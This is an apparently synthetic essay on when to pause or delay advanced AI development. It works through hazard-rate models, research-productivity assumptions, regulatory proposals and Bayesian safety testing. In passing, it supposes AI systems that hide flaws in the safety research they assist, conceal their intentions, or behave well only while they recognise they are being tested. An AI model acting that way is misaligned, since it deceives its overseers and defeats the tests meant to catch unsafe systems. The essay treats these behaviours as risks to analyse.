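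A longer pause late in development would help. In Rodriguez and Cox's Plan A scenario, development continues until AI systems outperform top experts in the mid-2030s and then pauses. In their account, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved it. Needing more than three months is compatible with a burst of progress, since 70% of the risk in Bostrom's model remains after the first 3.6 months.

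### Better tools and frozen tools

Researchers may also get more done later because their tools improve. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that current AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He thought slowing capability growth could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Gan considers his claim a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator could rely on, since nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Researchers could write code and run experiments much faster without making AI much safer.

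If the claim is right, the best time to pause depends on whether the tools keep improving during it. Suppose safety researchers produce one unit of work this year, better AI models double the researchers' output every year, and the dangerous system arrives after three years. Without a pause, they produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units. The table shows the effect of a one-year pause.

| One-year pause | Work before the system arrives | Increase |
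|---|---|---|
| At the start, tools stop improving | 8 units | 14% |
| At the end, tools stop improving | 11 units | 57% |
| At either time, tools keep improving | 15 units | 114% |

If a pause freezes the tools, an early one adds a year of research with the weakest models, while a late one adds a year with the third year's models, which produce four times as much. If the tools keep improving during the pause, it adds a year with even better models, whenever it happens. This resembles the difference between a field that grows as the technology gets closer and one that grows as time passes.

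A pause on training stronger AI models would probably stop some research tools from improving but not others. Researchers could still write better software for existing models, learn to use them well and run more copies of them. They could not get a more capable model without an exemption, and a model that is better at safety research is probably also better at capability research. In other fields, it is easier to improve the tools for safety research without advancing the risky technology. For example, a ban on altering viruses could still allow people to improve the machines that sequence them.

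Better tools may also make waiting less harmful. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on extending life, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible. The commenter adds that progress in this area has been slow so far.

The most useful tools for AI safety may themselves be dangerous. A model capable of doing much of the research might also be capable of hiding flaws in it. The time people spent checking its work would then limit how much it helped. The final system would be the most capable assistant in Bostrom's burst, but researchers would have the least experience of whether they could trust it.

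Simple arithmetic supports Carlsmith's point that time still matters when AI systems do much of the research, because the steps that remain slow take up most of a project's time. Suppose AI systems do half of a project's consecutive steps ten times as fast, while people do the rest, including the checking, at their usual speed. The project then takes 55% of its original time, so a 1.3-year pause is long enough for work that used to take about 2.4 years. If AI systems speed up 90% of the steps by the same factor, the pause is long enough for work that used to take about 6.8 years. Even then, researchers could finish the eight-year project only if they had started it before the pause.

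## What the extra research implies for the value of delay

A delay can allow plenty of useful research and still leave people worse off, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Binder's 2021 model of when to launch a superintelligent system compares the benefit of the research with the harm from those dangers. The model also applies to other technologies that are dangerous to introduce but protective afterwards, such as a biological capability that would permanently reduce the threat from pathogens.

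### When waiting pays

Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until year t without the technology, and p(t) the chance that introducing it in that year causes a catastrophe. The chance of getting through both dangers is

S(t) × (1 − p(t))

While people wait, S falls at the background hazard rate h, so dS/dt = −hS. Differentiating the product shows that waiting a little longer improves the overall chance as long as

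−dp/dt > h(1 − p)

The left side is how fast the step risk is falling. The right side is the state risk of waiting, multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed, because a background catastrophe leaves humanity worse off only if the launch would have succeeded.

If the step risk falls at a constant rate k, the left side is kp, and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches

p* = h/(h + k)

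In Binder's example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the step risk falls by about 10% a year, so humanity should accept a risk of about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes about 30 years to fall to 1%.

| Years of waiting | Step risk at launch | Chance of getting through both dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 95.7% |

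Almost three quarters of the total gain comes from the first ten years of net delay. A pause would probably have to last more than ten years to produce that much net delay.

The best length of delay depends on who decides. A government that fears a nuclear war might put its own hazard rate at 1% a year, in which case it would launch at a risk of 9.1%, after about 8 years instead of 30. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger if it makes the technology safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for humanity as a whole.

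That warning about publication holds only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch had it been delayed. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%, and the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have launched nearly three years later, at a higher risk of 9.1%.

### How much research it takes to keep the risk falling

Binder's k summarises everything that research achieves in a year. To see what it requires, suppose that the step risk is proportional to E^(−b), where E is all the protective research effort so far. The exponent b measures how much that effort helps. When b is 1, doubling the total halves the risk, and when b is 0.5, doubling it cuts the risk by 29%. If people currently do L person-years of research a year, differentiating gives

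k = bL/E

The risk therefore falls quickly when a year's work is large compared with all the work before it.

With constant staff, k shrinks every year. Suppose 100 researchers have already done 1,000 person-years of work and b is 1. The risk falls at a rate of 10% a year at first, 5% after ten years and 2.5% after thirty. Starting from a risk of 20% and with the same hazard rate of 0.1%, the best wait is about 36 years. The risk at launch is then 4.4%, compared with 1% if k stayed at 10%, and the chance of getting through both dangers is 92.3%, compared with 96.1%.

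A growing field can keep k constant. If the staff in this example grows by 10% a year, yearly effort and total effort rise in proportion, and the risk keeps falling at 10% a year. By year 30 the field has about 2,000 researchers. If b is 0.5, the staff has to grow by 20% a year to keep the risk falling at that rate, and the original 100 researchers become about 40,000 by year 30. Technical AI safety has recently grown at close to 20% a year, but a field would have to maintain that growth for three decades.

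The same relationship gives the value of the two-year delay from the earlier examples. Suppose the risk at arrival would be 10% without the delay, and b is 0.5.

| What determines the size of the staff | Increase in effort | Risk at arrival with the delay | Highest hazard rate at which the delay helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it stays constant | 20% | 9.1% | 0.48% a year |
| The calendar | 57% | 8.0% | 1.1% a year |
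| Nearness, with the delay known from the start | 5% | 9.8% | 0.14% a year |

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, all three delays improve the overall chance of survival, but the last does so by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At 0.3%, the last delay reduces that chance, while the other two still improve it. People who agree about the danger of the technology and the danger of waiting may still disagree about a delay because they have different expectations of how safety researchers will respond to it.

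### Counting the people who die while waiting

In Binder's model, the only outcome that matters is whether humanity survives. Bostrom's basic model of 2026 measures outcomes by the years of life that people alive today can expect, so every ordinary death during the wait is a loss. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to 1,400 years.

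If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would lengthen these people's lives on average at any risk below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If success added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

When people can wait, their expected remaining years from a launch in year t are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p)/m₁

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it. The left part is the time they live before the launch, and the right part is the time they can expect afterwards. If research lowers the risk at a rate r, the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches

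p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Bostrom's formula is Binder's with a death rate of 2.5% in place of a hazard rate of 0.1%, and a small correction in the numerator because people are still living while they wait. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk under Bostrom's formula is 18.6%. Starting from a risk of 20%, reaching that level takes 8 months, compared with 30 years to reach the acceptable level under Binder's formula.

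The next table starts from a risk of 80%. It compares Bostrom's formula with Binder's at a hazard rate of 0.1%.

| Yearly reduction in risk from research | Risk at launch, existing people's lives | Best wait, existing people's lives | Best wait, humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | None | 470 years |
| 1% | 69% | 14 years | 217 years |
| 3% | 44% | 20 years | 106 years |
| 10% | 19% | 14 years | 42 years |
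| 50% | 3.4% | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

For people alive today, both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If research hardly lowers the risk, they lose more by dying of ordinary causes during the wait than they gain from a slightly safer launch. If research lowers the risk very quickly, the work is soon done and further waiting adds little. Waiting longest makes sense when research lowers the risk by about 2% or 3% a year. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless and someone who thinks it is extremely productive can therefore both oppose a long delay.

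The same pattern holds when only humanity's survival counts, but waiting becomes pointless only if research lowers the risk by less than about 0.025% a year. The waits of several centuries should not be taken literally, because they assume that research keeps cutting the risk by the same percentage every year. By the formula for k, that would require the field to keep growing the whole time.

Bostrom's results depend on two other value judgments: whether to discount the future and how good life after the launch would be. Discounting at 3% a year makes the centuries after a launch less valuable today, so people have less reason to gamble for them. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, this increases the best wait from nothing to 29 years. But if life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the best policy in that case is again to launch immediately, because discounting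 also lowers the value of a better life that comes later.

Lost economic growth can count against a pause too. Houlden extended a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises growth to 30% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He tested a six-month pause that lowers that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases the pause reduced welfare because it postponed the growth. It raised welfare only when people kept valuing extra wealth as they got richer and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger safety gain. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%.

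### Objections to counting only lives in being

Some critics think Bostrom's count leaves out things that even the people he counts care about. One commenter on his paper objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, whatever happens to their own life expectancy. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he points out that it can be a reason for or against delay, since young people who have time to wait also care about parents who don't.

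Another reader imagined a technology that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Expected life-years are the same as in Bostrom's gamble, but this reader thought nearly everyone would find the bargain abhorrent. The example suggests that average life expectancy misses something important. However, the cases differ in a way that matters to many people, because in Bostrom's gamble everyone has the same chance and most outcomes leave no survivors.

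In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom focuses on people alive today, because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that the far future matters most. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction. He had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might live in the future, but left this for later work.

### The case for counting future generations

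On the impersonal view, a catastrophe is much worse than a delay because it destroys humanity's future rather than postponing it. If that future could last for millions of years and contain vast numbers of people, starting it a decade late loses very little of its value. Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point could be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

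That figure compares the safety gain only with the value lost through lateness. Humanity also has to survive the wait, which makes the longest worthwhile delay much shorter. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the risk from waiting cancels a one-percentage-point gain in safety in about ten years. Even at one in a million a year, roughly the natural hazard from asteroids and supervolcanoes combined, it cancels the gain in about 10,000 years. Binder's condition therefore still applies on the impersonal view, but h includes only dangers that would end humanity's prospects, not ordinary deaths.

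*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* roughly estimates that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research reduces that chance by about one percentage point. For other risks, it uses Ord's estimates, which are about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Together, these state risks add only a few thousandths of a percentage point a year, so a year's delay removes hundreds of times more risk than it adds.

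The margin is much narrower if synthetic biology or nanotechnology could soon end civilisation and superintelligence would prevent it. This is the strongest argument for hurrying, according to the report. If each year of delay makes a launch one percentage point more likely to succeed, waiting is justified under Binder's condition while the annual hazard rate is below 2% at the start, when a launch would have a 50% chance of failing, and below about 1% near the end. Both the 50% and the one point are guesses, and the second assumes fifty years of steady progress.

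The impersonal view also rests on contested moral assumptions. The researcher Matthew Barnett lists four behind Bostrom's 2003 argument: that two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one, that new people can replace existing people without moral loss, that a delay would not make the eventual civilisation less valuable by our standards, and that future welfare counts as much as present welfare. He finds the third especially weak, arguing that anyone who worries that AI will end up with the wrong values should also worry that human values will drift during a very long wait.

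### The value of a month

Gan measures the benefit of delay in smaller steps. In Gan's model of a developer that uses a constant share x of its computing power for capability research, the value of a month is the reduction in cumulative hazard when the developer goes slower and so arrives one month later:

V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

H′(x) is the hazard that a small increase in the research share adds, and τ(x) is the number of months that increase saves. As Gan notes, Binder and Bostrom answer the same question of whether one more month is worthwhile.

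In the main scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the first month of slowing down reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 73%. The extra safety knowledge removes about 0.108, and the extra month of exposure adds back 0.026. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the first month reduces cumulative hazard by only 0.017.

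The value of a month can also be negative, even when safety researchers are making progress. Suppose all the danger is a constant state risk, h a month before any safety research, which ends when the final system arrives in month T. Researchers add σ units of safety knowledge every month, at the same rate whatever the speed of development. The hazard in month t is then he^(−σt), and arriving a month later simply adds one more month of it:

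V = −he^(−σT)

With a hazard that starts at 1% a month and Gan's usual rate of learning, the total risk is 8.7% if the final system arrives in month 18 and 10.2% if it arrives in month 30. Researchers learn a great deal in the additional year, but that knowledge lowers the risk only in the months that the delay adds.

Delay becomes valuable again if there is a step risk at the end or if the systems grow more dangerous as they improve, because researchers can then prepare for a danger that lies ahead. They still have to learn something useful. If safety research produced nothing, a steady slowdown would increase the risk at every speed in Gan's scenario, since it lengthens the exposure. (The early pause that helped even without safety research did so only through the rapid catching up afterwards.)

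More productive research raises the value of a month's delay only up to a point. Beyond that, the value falls because less danger remains for another month of research to remove, as in Bostrom's cases of very fast progress. Making safety research 10% more productive than in Gan's main scenario lowers the value of a month's delay by 2% for developers at full speed, but by 33% for developers who have already slowed down a lot.

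A single company may not find another month's delay worthwhile even when it would benefit everyone. If three competing laboratories agreed on a common speed to protect their joint profits, they would accept another month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by as little as 0.0025, which is their monthly discount rate. A laboratory deciding alone would require a reduction of about 0.083, because it bears only a third of the danger its speed creates and improves its chance of winning the commercial prize by arriving sooner. Gan chose the strength of that competition so that the laboratories would develop at full speed. The size of the gap is therefore an assumption, but the reasons for it don't depend on the exact numbers.

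### Delays that slow all science

We have assumed so far that protective research continues during the delay. A recession, a cut in all research funding or a general hostility to science would slow protective research too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing all technology usually makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all levels gives

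Cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA

A slower society spends more time at each level of technology and so accumulates more risk. Suppose that, at the current pace, the hazard rate would be 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, 0.5% a year for the 50 years after that, and close to zero once people had developed good defences. The total risk is about 26%. If all technology advances at half that pace, each period takes twice as long, and the total risk is about 45%.

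If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology advances. Stopping progress permanently does not help either, because the hazard stays at its present level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine an event that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

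The result reverses if safety improves with time instead of with technology. In the paper's counterexample, the hazard rate is A multiplied by (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and the second factor represents policies and tools that improve with time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If it grows more slowly, as (1 + t)^0.25, the chance is 26%, and if it grows as 1 + t or faster, the chance is zero. A slowdown in this case gives people more protection at each level of technology, which is what supporters of a targeted delay hope for.

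Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a second reason to expect growth to reduce risk. A richer society has less need for extra consumption and more to lose in a catastrophe, so it is willing to give up more for safety. In their model, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α x^β, where x is the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest by banning risky production or paying for protection.

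Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. After technology improves tenfold, people could give up three quarters of their potential consumption, still consume two and a half times as much as before, and face a hazard rate 37% lower. Under sensible policy, risk can therefore rise at first and fall later as a society gets richer, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. The argument depends on governments making roughly this choice, so it offers little reassurance about a danger that a few companies or countries create without suffering most of the harm.

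Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also applies mainly to state risk. They find that faster progress can either raise or lower step risk. They also accept that changing the speed of particular technologies may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all science. So their result is a poor argument against delaying one technology while protective research continues.

The economist Matt Clancy tried to estimate whether faster science is worth its dangers. He assumes that a "time of perils" will begin when people can misuse new biological capabilities. An extra year of science brings the usual gains in health and income but makes that period start earlier. In his model, a later start helps because humanity might never have to go through the period, not because people use the time for protective research.

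If civilisation is not at risk, the benefits of science outweigh the harms unless the new dangers raise yearly mortality by at least 0.2% to 0.5%. Forecasts from a large tournament on existential risk are far below this. The answer is much less clear if extinction is possible. Specialists in the tournament gave a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the one given by superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction. In one version of the model, the specialists' estimates imply that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than about 400 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' estimates, the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to do more harm than good.

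Clancy thinks faster science is very unlikely to be harmful overall. He estimates a 25% chance that the specialists are right, a 50% chance that science can still affect when the dangers begin, and a 50% chance that faster science cannot make people safe sooner. Multiplying these gives about 6%. One reader objected that the calculation ignores the possibility that the danger is worse than the specialists think, and that multiplying several middling probabilities tends to give a misleadingly small result.

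The same reader would hold back only gain-of-function research and the most advanced AI, and speed up the rest of science. Clancy reaches a similar position through different reasoning. He favours reforms that accelerate science, alongside separate efforts to reduce the risks of particular technologies.

### Whether a long pause costs more than it gains

Barnett objected in 2023 to an indefinite pause on AI. He accepts that researchers would use the time to make AI safer, but expects each further year to help less than the one before. Meanwhile, the downsides of pausing may grow. He was uncertain whether a brief pause would be good or bad, so his argument is mainly about pauses of a decade or more with no fixed end.

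Of the drawbacks of a pause, Barnett stresses enforcement most. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, and by one estimate, better methods in computer vision halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, training a given system would become about 100,000 times cheaper, and many more people could afford to break the rules. He thinks stopping them for several decades would probably require a worldwide police state, and that the resulting harm to institutions could outlast the pause.

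Binder's condition shows how much a growing hazard rate could shorten the best wait. In the original example, the hazard rate stays at 0.1% and the best wait is 30 years, even though the third decade adds less than one percentage point to the chance of survival. Diminishing benefits alone therefore do not rule out a long delay. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% but grows by 10% a year, perhaps because secret projects become easier, the best wait falls to about 15 years, and the step risk at launch is 4.4% instead of 1%.

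The benefit of further delay may not start to diminish immediately. In Wei Dai's example of four safety problems, the second decade of a pause was worth slightly more than the first. This weakens Barnett's objection for pauses of 10 or 20 years, but it does not lower the cost of enforcing them.

Barnett also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a programme to close every plant. By contrast, the moratorium on recombinant DNA ended within months. Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI in a way that delays it by more than ten years and has no predictable end. Developers might also never be able to prove that a system is safe, particularly if it could hide its intentions.

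Bostrom describes another way this could happen. If the people who control deployment are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced it. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant government or an international body could postpone the technology indefinitely.

Even a small chance that a short delay becomes permanent can outweigh its benefit. With constant staff and a hazard rate of 0.1%, the two-year delay described earlier improves the overall chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points. If never having the technology would be as bad as a catastrophe, a 0.8% chance that the delay becomes permanent cancels that gain. The delay is worth more in a field that grows with calendar time, where the chance would have to be about 2% to cancel the gain. People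 who think humanity could do well without the technology would tolerate a much higher chance.

One reply to Barnett is that a long pause does not have to end in a police state, because governments and voters would probably end the pause first. The person who made this reply also thought that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause comes from outcomes other than an indefinite pause, such as shorter pauses. Barnett answered that people should be suspicious of campaigning for something harmful in the hope of getting something else.

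Another critic questioned whether a moratorium has to cover everything until it ends. Governments could keep strict rules in place permanently and allow particular kinds of AI as researchers showed them to be safe, much as a ban on nuclear tests still allows nuclear power stations. People would then get some of the technology's benefits during the delay, so they would lose less from each extra year. Barnett said he had no objection to such rules if anyone knew how to write them, but he did not consider them a pause.

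## Making an estimate when research productivity is unknown

Nobody has measured how much a year of protective research lowers the danger of a technology, so an estimate of what a delay achieves has to be a range. Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, which converts extra effort into lower risk. In the rule used earlier, the risk when the technology arrives is proportional to E^(−b), where E is the total protective effort up to that point. If a delay raises total effort from E₀ to E₁, it multiplies the risk by (E₁/E₀)^(−b).

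If a two-year delay raises effort by 5% and b is 0.25, the risk falls by about 1%, for example from 10% to 9.9%. If the same delay raises effort by 57% and b is 1, the risk falls by about 36%, from 10% to 6.4%. The table shows the fall in risk for these and intermediate values, all of which are illustrative.

| Increase in effort | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
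| 20% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| 57% | 10.7% | 20.2% | 36.3% |

### A two-year pause from start to finish

These figures assume that the technology arrives two years late and that nobody moves into protective work. A full estimate for a two-year pause also has to account for how long the pause actually delays the technology and how much redirected people and equipment add to protective work.

The next table gives illustrative low, middle and high values for each input, most of them taken from examples in earlier sections. The middle value for net delay, 12 months, is close to what Gan's equations give for a 24-month pause that everyone observes. The low value of six months allows for rivals who do not pause, and the high value of 24 months is possible only if computing power and methods do not improve during the pause. The figures for redirected inputs are shares of the work people would have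 done without the pause. They correspond to 40 or 400 extra person-years in a field that would otherwise have done 1,000 person-years of work.

The last two columns show how far the risk falls when one input is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Fall in risk, low value | Fall in risk, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net delay | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 4.2% | 10.2% |
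| What determines the size of the staff | Nearness | Nothing, it stays constant | The calendar | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| Redirected inputs | None | 4% | 40% | 4.7% | 18.4% |
| Exponent b | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2% | 12.3% |

With every input at its middle value, 100 researchers who would have done 1,000 person-years of work in ten years do another 100 person-years during the net delay. Redirected researchers add 40, for a total of 1,140. The risk falls to 1.14^(−0.5), or 94%, of its former level, so a 10% risk becomes about 9.4%.

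Varying the redirected inputs changes the estimate most, almost entirely by raising it. Redirected inputs can matter more than the net delay because halted researchers are available for the whole two years, even if the technology arrives only six months late. But the high value requires half of the halted researchers to switch and be fully productive immediately, and nothing like that happened in the past moratoria. If redirected inputs could add at most 10%, they would increase the reduction in risk to only 8.7%, and the exponent and the growth of the field would matter most.

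The pause reduces the risk by 0.4% in relative terms if all four inputs are low and by 49% if all four are high, though these extremes are less likely than the values between them. The three values of each input make 81 combinations, and the median reduction is about 9%. Excluding the eight lowest and eight highest results, the range is 1.6% to 31%. These figures treat all combinations as equally likely for simplicity, but some inputs are probably correlated. For instance, a strictly enforced pause would make the net delay longer and leave halted researchers with fewer ways to continue their old work.

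The range is wide enough to change the decision about whether to pause. If the risk would be 10% without a pause, pausing improves the overall chance of survival in the all-low case only when other dangers carry a hazard rate below about 0.08% a year. The limit is 0.7% in the middle case and 2.7% in the all-high case. At the 0.1% rate used in earlier examples, the pause does slightly more harm than good in the all-low case and is worthwhile in the other two.

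### Proposals to slow AI development

A government may have to write rules before anyone can narrow this range. The AI Futures Project published four tentative proposals for the United States in August 2026, after working on them for about a week. It suggests starting with a pause, which is the simplest, and moving towards rules that would work better but be harder to carry out.

| Proposal | Example setting | Main difficulty |
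|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Safety research has no computing power of its own |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at early, less dangerous stages |
| Age limit on models used for AI research | Companies may use only models at least nine months old | Inspectors have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
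| Limit on risk | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors have to estimate the risk |

The AI Futures Project considers the limit on risk the best of the four proposals if a government can run it competently. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would forecast the danger from each company over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their forecasts. A company could stay under the limit by slowing down, withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, or choosing a safer design that was ten times less efficient. With fixed shares of computing power, companies have to slow down by the same amount whether or not that makes them safer.

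Because the forecasts are matters of opinion, companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Assessors might also reward precautions against near-term accidents and neglect research that becomes useful only years later. The AI Futures Project cites an outside risk assessment as an existing example, but that assessment contains no numerical estimate of risk.

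Even if the forecasts were accurate, a limit of 1% a month would be very permissive. The proposal contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Limiting both danger and delay

A government that slows its own companies also has to worry about foreign rivals, so it may want to limit the delay as well as the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines whether a regulator can guarantee both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

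The numbers are all judgments, taken from a scenario that the AI Futures Project made up "for the sake of example". In it, the full-speed path to the final system takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which good regulation could cut to about 40%. There are three leading companies, and a halt in the United States would give China about a year's work to catch up.

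Gan's equations also include the assumptions about computing power described earlier, and a productivity of safety research fitted to the fall from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The hazard rate is limited to 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

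Whether safety researchers can meet both limits depends on how long they need to make the final system safe enough:

1. Without any safety research, merely operating the final system would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit.
2. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, they learn 2.74 times as fast as usual, and each halving takes 2.9 months.
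4. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months at the fitted productivity.
5. The regulator has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

If research is less productive, the 17.2 months grow in inverse proportion to productivity, reaching 30 when productivity is about 57% of the fitted value (17.2/30). At that level, each month of ordinary safety research removes about 4.8% of later danger instead of 8.3%. If productivity is any lower, no policy can satisfy both limits.

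The regulator would then have to relax one of them. Gan's equations show the least it would have to give up. The table shows the best conceivable results, and any real policy would do worse.

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Shortest time to make the final system safe enough | Shortest delay that satisfies the limit on danger | Strictest monthly limit possible with a 12-month delay |
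|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | None | 0.2% |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 12 months | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 16 months | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 51 months | 38% |

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient. The calculation assumes that safety research uses all the computing power for 30 months, which leaves none for developing the final system. It also includes only the danger of operating that system, not the danger of the last advance needed to reach it.

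Gan finds a policy that satisfies both limits if productivity is at least 0.69. Developers stop capability research for a year and put all their computing power into safety research. They then follow their original path a year late, using an eighth of their computing power for capability research and the rest for safety. Nobody has shown whether a suitable policy exists if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

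Customers get nothing for 30 months under this policy. Over five years they lose 13% of the value of AI services, because most of that value comes after the final system arrives. The chance of catastrophe is about 8% if productivity is 0.69. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

These thresholds fall from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59 if the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18. They are the same whether the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan lowers the limit on danger in the same proportion. The thresholds depend much more on how much knowledge is lost. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the end of the path, the policy of learning for a year works only at a productivity of 1.07 or more, which is higher than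 the fitted value.

How research reduces danger matters even more. In Gan's model, each month of work at a given pace removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, however much work came before it. Under the E^(−b) rule with b at 1, each halving takes as much work as everything before it. Cutting the danger 57-fold would require total effort to reach 57 times its current level, so researchers who had already worked for two years would need another 112 years at the same pace. The 17.2 months are therefore a minimum only if safety research does not get steadily harder.

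A limit on monthly danger can also leave total danger high. A hazard rate of 0.0492 per month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, about the same as developing at full speed. Gan's policy ends with a much lower risk because the hazard is far below the limit most of the time. A regulator who cared about total danger would do better to limit the hazard accumulated over the whole path, although researchers would still need enough time to reduce the hazard.

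### What a regulator can promise anyway

A regulator without a lower bound on research productivity can still promise dates by fixing how much computing power goes to each use. This rule sets the speed of capability research directly, regardless of how well safety research goes, so the regulator has to accept whatever danger results.

In Gan's example of such a rule, safety research gets 25% of computing power, capability research gets 7.7%, and customers get the rest. The final system arrives in month 30 however productive safety research is. The chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Under the rule, it falls to about 16% if safety research is as productive as the fitted value, 40% if it is half as productive, and 60% if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance rises to about 80%.

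A limit on monthly danger fixes the hazard and lets the dates vary, which can lead to worse results when research is unproductive. Gan simulated a regulator who slows developers just enough to keep them under the limit. For this comparison, Gan rescaled the danger so that developing at full speed always carried a 75% chance of catastrophe. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the limit delays some stages by 52 months and raises the chance of catastrophe to about 95%, because danger accumulates during the years developers spend just below the limit.

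A cautious regulator who knows very little about productivity might therefore prefer fixed shares. They lower the risk less than the best policy for each case would, but they keep the delay within the permitted year.

### Choosing a rule instead of a date

So far, the regulator has had to settle the policy in advance. If it can run tests during a delay, it can change its plans as it learns, so it can choose a rule such as "wait until the system passes two tests" instead of a date. Bostrom's model of safety testing, described earlier, shows how such a rule works.

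Developers consider the chance that launching the finished AI system would cause a catastrophe equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time.

Developers update their estimate after each result with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely. Their average estimate starts at 50%, and safety work lowers it to 40% by the first test. A pass then lowers it to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. The table below gives the estimates at the second test, in about month 7.

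| Results of the first two tests | Chance of these results | Estimated risk if launched in month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 49% | 13% |
| One pass and one failure | 31% | 45% |
| Two failures | 21% | 56% |
| No tests | – | 32% |

A developer committed to launching in month 7 would accept an average risk of 32%. If the developer instead launched in month 7 only when the system had passed two tests, and otherwise continued safety work, it would launch then about half the time, at a risk of 13%. Bostrom finds the best rule by working backwards from a distant final date. For each date and each estimate of the risk, he compares the value of launching immediately with the value of waiting for more safety work and tests.

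In this model, passing a single test barely helps to distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, because the first passes 90% of the time and the second 80%. The tests are much better at identifying a system that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out the possibility that a system recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts. If that happens, passes are weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

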